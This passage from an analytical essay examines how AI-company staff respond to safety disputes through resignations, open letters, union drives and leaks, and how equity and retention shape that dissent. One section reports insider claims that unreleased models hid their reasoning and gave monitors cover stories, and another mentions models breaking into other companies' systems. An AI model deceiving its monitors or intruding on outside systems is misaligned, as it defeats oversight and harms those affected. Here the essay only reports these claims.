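Sharma, who had led the safeguards research team, left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before version 3.0 came out. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* describes his resignation letter as cryptic and reports that he wrote of global crises and a conflict with the organisation's values. The headline overstates his role, since his team was only one part of Anthropic's safety work.

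There is no sign that Sharma gave the lost pledge as his reason for resigning, although if Thomas is right about the drafts, he could have read one before he left. His charge that values and actions had diverged could refer to almost anything the company did. It may describe a serious breach of an ideological contract, but an outsider has nothing to check it against, so the case has to stay unclassified.

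Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week. Global News reports that she announced it in a New York Times essay, citing the company's advertising strategy and its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a last resort, but this was a statement of preference rather than a commitment. OpenAI had also published rules for the advertisements, including one that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow the rules but feared that later ones would not, once the company depended on the income.

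Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, had left OpenAI the previous September. He reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI had said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. Researchers who accepted that had not agreed to hold back work because it made the product look bad. If Cunningham's account is accurate, he could reasonably have seen this as a breach, but showing that OpenAI broke a promise would require knowing what assurances he actually received.

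The most widely read resignation did not concern any identifiable promise. Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly.

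A day later he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. His case is therefore closest to the third version of the Larkfield story. He and Anthropic disagreed about whether racing was an acceptable response to the danger, and Anthropic had not promised to stay out of the race.

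The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) included a caption about the removed pause pledge, and a reader could easily conclude that Coxon had resigned over it. The change may have contributed to his general distrust, but he reportedly joined Anthropic after it. By his own account he had been there for four months, while the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that he arrived only in July. Version 3.0 was already in force on either date, so he can hardly have joined expecting Anthropic to keep the old pledge, unless he had not noticed the change.

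Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The policy gave less reassurance than it would have a year before, because it no longer obliged Anthropic to pause alone. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). It stated no test for when the two conflict, so Coxon and the company could both cite this apparent commitment and reach opposite conclusions.

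Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his spokesperson and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, as paddo reports. Several of Coxon's former colleagues also backed parts of his account. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and Amodei had just ruled out a halt in an essay on pacing development.

Hitzig and Coxon both left because of what they expected their employer to do later. Surveys of breach would miss this because they measure whether people think their employer has kept its promises, and Coxon might have said that Anthropic had on the day he resigned. For someone who works on a technology that could cause irreversible harm, it can make sense to leave before a breach, because a warning afterwards may come too late. Leaving early also makes the warning harder to check. Outsiders have nothing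 yet to compare with Coxon's forecast, whereas they can compare OpenAI's pledge with the processors it delivered.

Coxon did give them one reason to think he was sincere. Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and he left after four, although he still held equity in OpenAI. In the calculation for Ines, leaving before vesting means a loss of 30, which is enough that she never leaves. Coxon accepted the equivalent loss and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. His sacrifice has no bearing on whether his forecast is correct.

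### Who is missing from the public cases

The attention a dispute gets is a poor guide to whether it involves a broken promise. According to paddo's figures, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Leike's case has the best evidence of a broken promise, but it drew less than a twentieth of the views of Coxon's, in which no promise has been identified.

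People who leave quietly attract almost no attention. Suppose one developer breaks a promise and 20 of its 100 safety staff resign, while another openly changes its policy and loses five. If one person from each company publicly explains their decision to leave, an outsider sees one resignation at each and may conclude that the two events upset staff equally, even though four times as many people left the first company.

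Not every departure reflects a dispute. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in early February 2026, days before Sharma, and became OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. His announcement, quoted by VKTR, warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. He was taking a safety job at Anthropic's main rival, so the warning doesn't by itself show that he left in protest. VKTR lists two more people who left Anthropic around the same time, but their names alone don't show whether either had a grievance.

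Staff who believe their employer has broken a promise but stay and say nothing are even harder to find. The public evidence available now would be the same whether no Anthropic employees regarded version 3.0 as a betrayal or 30 did but stayed and kept quiet. The absence of resignations over the change is therefore weak evidence that staff accepted it.

The reasons people give for leaving are also incomplete. A departing researcher may want to protect former colleagues or keep a future employer happy. Some face legal limits on what they can say, such as the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024. Resignation letters also have to be short, so they tend to reduce years of small disappointments to one principle. Leike's account mentions both computing power and a long disagreement about priorities, and outsiders cannot tell whether he would have stayed if OpenAI had provided all the computing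 power it had promised.

The evidence is thinnest on whether people objected before they left, which would best separate Hirschman's prediction from Rusbult's. Leike clearly did. It is not known whether Sharma, Hitzig or Coxon did, and journalists rarely ask. A farewell post may not show it either, because a researcher who had spent a year writing memos to executives could publish the same post as one who had never raised the subject.

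## Dissent by staff who stay

Employees who object and keep their jobs can argue with their managers, talk to reporters anonymously, sign a public statement, or threaten to resign as a group. An argument with a manager stays inside the company and mainly risks the employee's standing. Someone who talks to a reporter risks more if the company finds out. Employees who sign a statement publicly identify themselves as objectors, and those who threaten to resign may have to follow through.

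### Arguing inside Google

Google staff have opposed the company's military work since 2018. That year about 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract, as The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) recounts. Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

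Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent this, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026). He took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In his own time he wrote a framework of limits for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. When nobody responded, he turned to the chief executive. According to Turner, Google never evaluated the framework, and before the company signed, senior managers insisted that it would not give in to the Pentagon.

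Turner left after that. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that he had spent months urging stronger restrictions, so like Leike he resigned after his objections failed. Dean seems to have had some sympathy, since he had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms and was fighting the Pentagon's response in court. Turner asks why Dean didn't firmly oppose the deal. Dean may have lacked the power to stop it, much like the restaurant managers who could do little for employees who spoke up, or he may have had the power and not used it, in which case the obstacle was his judgement.

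Google had dropped its written pledge 14 months before it signed the contract, so signing did not break a pledge still in force. The contract resembles Larkfield's second version, although Nolan describes the removal as quiet. But Turner reports that senior managers assured him in 2026 that Google would hold out. If they did, they gave him a new expectation that the company then failed to meet. Turner also writes that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, insisted after the signing that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Only Turner's side of these conversations is public.

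Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on electricity grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal. She used a mixture of sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). This would probably count as neglect in Rusbult's scheme, which treats neglect as passive, but Liguori meant it as a protest. She also took part in a union campaign, and resigned in October. She therefore used voice, neglect and exit within about six months, and a survey could have put her in any of the three categories depending on when it was taken.

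Both people lost their argument and then left, but their cases are weak evidence of how often internal argument works, because outsiders mostly hear about the arguments that failed. If Ines persuaded Larkfield's executives to restore the three weeks of testing, she would have no reason to publish a long essay about it, and the executives would have no reason to announce that they had nearly skipped the tests.

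### Talking to reporters

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a cover story. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

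The sources didn't all ask for the same thing, and the debates included whether to use future frontier models only internally and whether to train them at all. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Like Hitzig's and Coxon's fears, these are about what a company will do next, and the report doesn't identify a commitment that either company had broken.

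OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Both companies took these steps before the article appeared, so the article did not cause them. The same staff may still have pressed for them internally.

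It is also unclear how many employees spoke, because Mills's "more than two dozen sources" on the debates included people outside the two companies. "Many employees" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, and nobody has published a count. Several sources could also be describing the same worried team.

Anonymous sources can still supply evidence that no one else would. Fortune, for example, relied on them to report that OpenAI had refused requests for processors. Employees also have good reasons to withhold their names. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind researchers' contracts bar them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. Liguori published the contract when she resigned, and Steinhorn says DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause.

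### Signing a letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind.

| | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all stayed anonymous, which suggests that they thought signing by name was risky.

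The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they had already earned. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would support open criticism, as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

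No developer is known to have adopted all four of the letter's principles. OpenAI answered that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Under pressure from press reports, it had begun releasing former staff from non-disparagement terms the month before. Legislators in California and Washington later took up protection for AI whistleblowers, though the letter was only one of several influences.

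The signatories asked for protection for people who might later report a danger or a broken commitment. They did not accuse any company of releasing a particular unsafe model.

Staff have also used letters to oppose a specific decision. More than 600 Google employees signed one against the 2026 Pentagon deal, but the deal went ahead. The signatories were about one in 300 of the people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet, compared with about one in 20 for the Maven petitioners in 2018. Google also had more to lose by giving in than it did in 2018. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed similar agreements, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. Google had also shown that it would fire protesters when it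 dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins in 2024 over a contract with Israel.

### A petition that the bosses signed

The largest statement by AI staff, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. In it, employees of several frontier developers warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Notebookcheck, a technology site, found 1,293 names on the statement's page on the morning of 30 July. By September, Nolan put the number above 1,300.

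The signatories did not ask any company to slow down or accuse any employer of breaking a promise. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), a policy specialist who had talked to many of them said they did not want a pause. The signatories wrote that every company was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is similar to Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause.

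Senior leaders signed too, among them Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leike and Sutskever signed while at their new companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

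Whether the statement counts as voice depends on the definition. Morrison's covers only what employees tell their superiors, so it excludes an appeal to the government. Hirschman's is much broader and includes collective petitions and appeals to an authority above management, but he had in mind people trying to change what management was doing, and here management agreed with the staff. The statement is best described as staff and executives lobbying a government together. They were speaking up about the industry, which is poor evidence that anyone is willing to oppose an employer.

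The calculation for Ines shows why. Speaking up against Larkfield's executives was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 20%. If Larkfield's chief executive had already signed the same petition, she might lose 1 instead of 20 by signing, and a chance just above 1% would be enough. Nanda signed both letters. He was the only current employee to sign the 2024 letter by name, and one of about 200 signatories from Google in 2026.

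The numbers are also approximate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of 28 July that takes company sizes from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These employees include salespeople, lawyers and engineers as well as safety staff. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been indifferent or been on holiday. People also kept signing after the count.

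Some signatories went further in the personal comments they added. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. His comment comes much closer to asking something of an employer, but he alone signed it.

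Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement understated the danger. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" let the public imagine a security problem while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. The organisers got more than a thousand signatures partly by leaving out anything that would have divided the companies from their staff.

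When Coxon resigned that September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on his own account that "Jacob is correct here" and that staff really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most concerned, and that developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

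Their statements took more nerve than signing a petition, because they were agreeing with Coxon just after he had accused their employer of irresponsibility. They backed his account of the risk but, in what Nolan quotes, didn't ask Anthropic to do anything differently or allege that it had broken a commitment. Amodei then partly agreed with Coxon, which made the statements less risky for the staff who made them. Hubinger seems to have kept his job, since Mills still described him as Anthropic's alignment lead in late November.

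### Threatening to leave or stop work

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees sent the board a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them, unless the board's members resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his removal, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

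The OpenAI staff protest is the clearest success of any collective protest at an AI company, but the staff wanted their chief executive back and were not enforcing a safety commitment. Their letter accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. However, OpenAI had presented the board's power over the company as a safeguard for that mission, and the staff arguably overrode it. Money also mattered, because employees were about to sell shares at a high price and the crisis had put the sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported that some employees felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft.

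In the Dutch cases, threats to resign mostly ended badly, but those employees acted alone. OpenAI's board faced losing nearly all the company's staff at once to an employer ready to take them, and most senior managers sided with the employees. Investors and Microsoft were also pressing the board, so the letter alone may not have been enough.

A safety team would find this much harder. Suppose Ines threatens to resign over the shortened test, and the risk of dismissal raises the expected harm to her from 20 to 40. With a 5% chance of success on her own, the threat is worth 0.05 × 100 − 40 = −35. If all 20 testers make the threat together and have a 50% chance, it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 to each of them. Each tester should therefore join only if they expect enough of the others to. Even if all 20 joined, Larkfield's executives could release the model without them, whereas OpenAI could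 not have run without 700 of its staff.

DeepMind employees in London are trying to build more permanent pressure through a union. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would let the union bargain for everyone in the office. Only union members voted, though news reports sometimes give the figure as 98% of DeepMind's workers. The members want to end the military use of Google's AI, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The wider campaign includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. One researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had always come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough".

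DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The union's own announcement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), presents the agreement to hold talks as a historic first. By 1 December the office's roughly 1,200 employees were expecting a vote soon, according to Steinhorn, who relies mainly on two anonymous union supporters and Liguori. These sources say DeepMind now argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday and hours. If that argument holds, staff could win the vote and still have no say over military contracts.

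### Which decisions changed

| Protest | Asked of whom | How many | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | Google, to drop a contract | About 4,000 | Changed: Google did not renew |
| OpenAI staff threat, 2023 | The board, to reinstate Altman and resign | More than 700 of about 770 | Changed: Altman returned |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies, to protect critics | 13 | Discussed; no company known to have accepted all four principles |
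| Turner's internal campaign, 2026 | Google's leaders, to limit military use | 1, with some support | Unchanged: Google signed |
| Letter against the Pentagon deal, 2026 | Google, to stay out of the deal | More than 600 | Unchanged |
| DeepMind union campaign, 2026 | DeepMind, for recognition and a say over military work | 98% of union members who voted | Talks agreed; military work unchanged |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The US government, to support pacing tools | 1,293 on 30 July | Discussed; two companies endorsed it |
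| Hubinger and Marks, 2026 | Nobody in particular | 2 | No decision at issue |
| Axios's sources, 2026 | No single request | More than two dozen, not all employees | Discussed; companies described earlier steps |

In both protests that changed a decision, staff made a single demand that one body could meet immediately. Many staff took part, and some resigned or said they would. Two cases can't establish a rule, especially since Google had little to lose by giving up Maven and OpenAI's board was under pressure from all sides. Neither protest was about a broken safety commitment.

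Protests can get credit for decisions that had other causes. After *Pacing the Frontier*, Altman told reporters he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training that summer. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among staff, but the two companies' models had just broken into other companies' systems, which was reason enough to stop and investigate. On 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Nobody had asked OpenAI to stop, so this didn't contradict the statement.

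A company can also reverse a concession that staff have won. Google kept its weapons pledge for less than seven years, and DeepMind's employees are now campaigning to restore it.

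## Retention: how many leave, and what pay, equity and exit agreements do

Most employees who leave an AI company make no public statement, and AI companies rarely publish how many people leave. Data firms therefore estimate turnover from the career histories people post on sites such as LinkedIn. If someone's profile lists a job at OpenAI from March 2022 and a job elsewhere from June 2023, the firm counts one hire and, fifteen months later, one departure.

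### Counts from career profiles

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks hundreds of millions of careers. It calculated the share of each company's recruits who were still there at the end of their second year. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says these recruits were hired from 2021 to early 2023, so the figures are older than their 2025 publication date suggests. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (Gergely, 2026) still quoted them in June 2026, and SignalFire (2026) gave no newer rates for AI developers.

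Zeki Data, a British firm, has a more recent count of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Implied yearly leaving rate | Hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
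| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The yearly rate assumes that the same share of recruits leaves each year. OpenAI kept 67% over two years, which equals keeping about 82% each year, so about 18% left per year.

SignalFire can't separate Meta's AI researchers from its other staff, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta AI as a separate employer. Neither SignalFire's 2026 report nor Nolan gives a figure for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Retention at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to assess because both companies are young, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

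The number of hires per leaver depends on growth as well as retention. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 and hires 200 has a ratio of 2. If it loses the same 100 but hires 2,200, the ratio is 22. Nolan also reports that research and engineering staff grew by an average of about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, about 4% of Anthropic's average headcount left that year and about 14% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's retention is still better on this estimate, but by less than the ratios of 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI suggest.

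DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, so its 78% may be out of date. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, which had been one of the company's main attractions. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. That sounds like a breach of an ideological contract, though current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Zeki's figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

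Many of the people who leave keep working on frontier models. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

None of these counts separates safety staff from other researchers. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, so it might not count someone who led a safety team, as Leike did. Anthropic's ratio is for the year before it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, so it doesn't measure how staff reacted to that decision.

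### Fourteen departures from a team of 30

The best-known count of safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI, and that departures during 2024 had left only about 16. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* names ten of those who left, including Schulman and the two leaders of the Superalignment team.

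Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI and had already left when most of the others resigned, and both of his numbers are approximate. In its reply to Goldman, OpenAI defended its safety record but gave no count of its own. No later headcount of the same group is publicly known, though senior people continued to leave. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more capable AI, left in October 2024, and Lilian Weng, a vice-president responsible for safety research, left the following month. Weng reportedly rejoined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

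OpenAI's company-wide rate gives a rough idea of how unusual 14 departures would be. With a yearly leaving rate of 18%, a team of 30 should lose 30 × 0.18 = 5.4 people in a year. If each person decides independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of them leave:

P(*k*) = C(30, *k*) × 0.18^*k* × 0.82^(30 − *k*)

Here C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. The probabilities for 14 or more departures add up to about 0.0003, or one in 3,400. This total depends heavily on how long the departures took.

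| Period | Chance that one person leaves | Expected departures | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 12.5% | 3.8 | 1 in 220,000 |
| One year | 18% | 5.4 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two years | 33% | 9.9 | 1 in 12 |

Kokotajlo's account fits the eight-month row best. Had the same losses taken two years, they would have been high for OpenAI but not remarkable.

These odds are too extreme, though, because teammates don't decide independently. They have the same managers and the same shortage of processors, they hear about a broken promise on the same day, and they may be able to sell shares on the same date. When one of them leaves, the others have more work and fewer friends at the office, and a rival that has hired one member of a team knows which others to recruit.

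Researchers at other AI companies have recently followed departing colleagues. After John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his colleagues on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, soon followed him. Zeki's founder told Nolan that researchers who set up their own companies were "bringing some of their friends with them". Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving the start-up Thinking Machines just after a group had left, and that one of them was going to OpenAI, as some of that group had.

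Suppose each member of a team has a 50% chance of leaving in one year out of ten, when something goes badly wrong, and about a 14% chance in the other nine. The long-run average is still 18%, but the chance of losing 14 or more people in a given year rises from one in 3,400 to about one in 14, almost entirely because of the bad years.

So something probably did go wrong for OpenAI's safety staff as a group in 2024, but the departure numbers alone don't show what it was. Possible causes include the broken pledge of computing power, the loss of the team's leaders, the fight over Altman's removal and the chance to do similar work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". The departures could still have had a common cause, since 14 people can reach the same conclusion separately after watching the same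 events.

### What companies do to keep people

Employers use pay and contracts to discourage resignations, and these can also affect whether staff speak up. The table shows the likely direction of each effect.

| Arrangement | Leaving | Objecting inside | Criticising publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Less, until it vests | Unclear | Less |
| A chance to sell shares | More | Probably more | Probably more |
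| Retention bonus | Less, until the last payment | Unclear | Less, until the last payment |
| Non-compete period | Less, or later | Probably less | Little direct effect |
| Non-disparagement clause | Little effect | Little effect | Less |

Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay and improve the company, but they can lose it if the company dismisses them for objecting. This risk can be greatest in the first months, because many companies make new staff wait before any shares vest. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had ended this waiting period for new employees, partly so that they would take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. OpenAI probably meant research risks, but the change also makes it safer for a new researcher to object to a release.

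Vested shares can also discourage public criticism, because their owner loses money if the company's value falls. Suppose Ines's shares at Larkfield have vested and are worth 200 on the scale used earlier. With a 30% chance of changing the decision, a public departure was worth 25 to her and a quiet one 15. If she expected her criticism to reduce the share price by 5%, she would expect to lose 10, making the two options equal. If she expected a larger fall, leaving quietly would be better for her. An objection made in a meeting would not affect the price, so owning shares gives her a reason to complain inside the company rather than to reporters.

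### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 18 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more and most staff much less.

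Before Anthropic's listing, an employee could own valuable shares and still need her salary, although some sold part of their holdings to private investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. On the first day of public trading, current and former staff, together with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most of the rest are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the listing. The lock-up lifts in stages, with about 303 million more shares released on 15 December, similar batches in January and February, and the remainder over the following year.

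Unlike vesting, a lock-up gives an employee little reason to stay, because if she resigns she keeps her vested shares and only has to wait to sell them. But it keeps her exposed to the share price, which fell from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 two days later. Someone with 100,000 shares lost $2.3 million on paper, and a public warning that lowered the price by another dollar would cost her $100,000 more. One researcher's warning would rarely have a measurable effect on so large a company, but she might still worry about colleagues whose savings depend on the same price.

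Staff who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to leave and have less to lose by speaking. If unhappy researchers at Anthropic have been staying or keeping quiet because of money, departures should rise after the dates when shares can be sold, and some of those who leave should say more than earlier leavers did. A rise would not by itself be evidence of broken commitments, because contented employees also retire or start companies when they become rich.

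### Stock options and whistleblowing

The best field evidence on equity and silence comes from accounting fraud. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied American companies accused of misstating their finances and the stock options those companies granted to employees other than top executives. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a price set when the option is granted. The companies granted more options while they were misreporting than comparable companies did, and those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblowing allegation.

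Stock options leave employees especially exposed to bad news about the company. Suppose an employee has options to buy shares at $80, and the shares now trade at $100. Using her options now would gain her about $20 per share. If a scandal lowers the price to $90, a shareholder loses 10%, but her gain from using the options falls by half.

The researchers interpret the extra options as an attempt to discourage whistleblowing. The evidence fits that, but the companies were not a random sample. A fast-growing company short of cash may both pay staff in options and be tempted to exaggerate its profits. Some employees may also have objected privately without stopping the misreporting, and a count of known allegations would miss those objections.

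The study gives reason to worry that equity may keep safety staff from reporting to outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about whether equity keeps them from arguing with their managers. The study also concerns fraud, which is illegal, and false accounts can be checked against the real ones, whereas many disputes over AI safety are about forecasts.

### The case for keeping critics inside

Equity may also do some good by keeping worried employees at the company, where they can object. A safety researcher who resigns loses access to the evidence. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, while the public may get a redacted version. A former employee who sees only the public version can't compare the two to check whether Anthropic left out anything important.

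When an early employee leaves, her replacement may also care less about the mission. 新智元 reports that Amodei warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. If that is right, each early employee who leaves makes the company a little less likely to hear objections, which is what Hirschman feared. Rusbult's pooled studies also support the case for equity, since people who had invested more in their jobs reported speaking up more and neglecting their work less.

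Large shareholdings have not silenced everyone, but the two cases here don't show that staff with a lot of equity will openly oppose their employer. Mills reports that two months before the listing, Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that AI development was quickly becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe, though he was quoting an essay by his own chief executive. Her article about employees' fears over unreleased models appeared six days after trading began, but her sources were anonymous.

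The argument works best when objections have a reasonable chance of success. In the earlier calculation, equity kept Ines at Larkfield whether that chance was 30% or 10%, but at 10% she stayed and said nothing. Larkfield could make speaking up safer by guaranteeing that anyone dismissed after raising a safety concern would keep their unvested shares. Equity would still discourage Ines from resigning, but she would no longer risk losing it by objecting.

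### Bonuses, rival offers and non-competes

A retention bonus is money that an employee receives only if she stays until a set date. In August 2025 OpenAI awarded special bonuses, payable in instalments over two years, to many of its researchers and engineers, some of whom Meta had been offering very large sums to move. A cash bonus discourages leaving in much the same way as unvested equity, but it doesn't shrink when the share price falls. It should therefore do less to discourage criticism, as long as managers can't cancel it or give the next one only to people who have been agreeable.

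Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented employees Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. He said his staff were staying anyway. If a company raised pay only for the people rivals wanted, its other employees might see that as a broken commitment. But people who turn down a large offer because they believe in a company's mission may be the least willing to stay if they decide the company has abandoned it.

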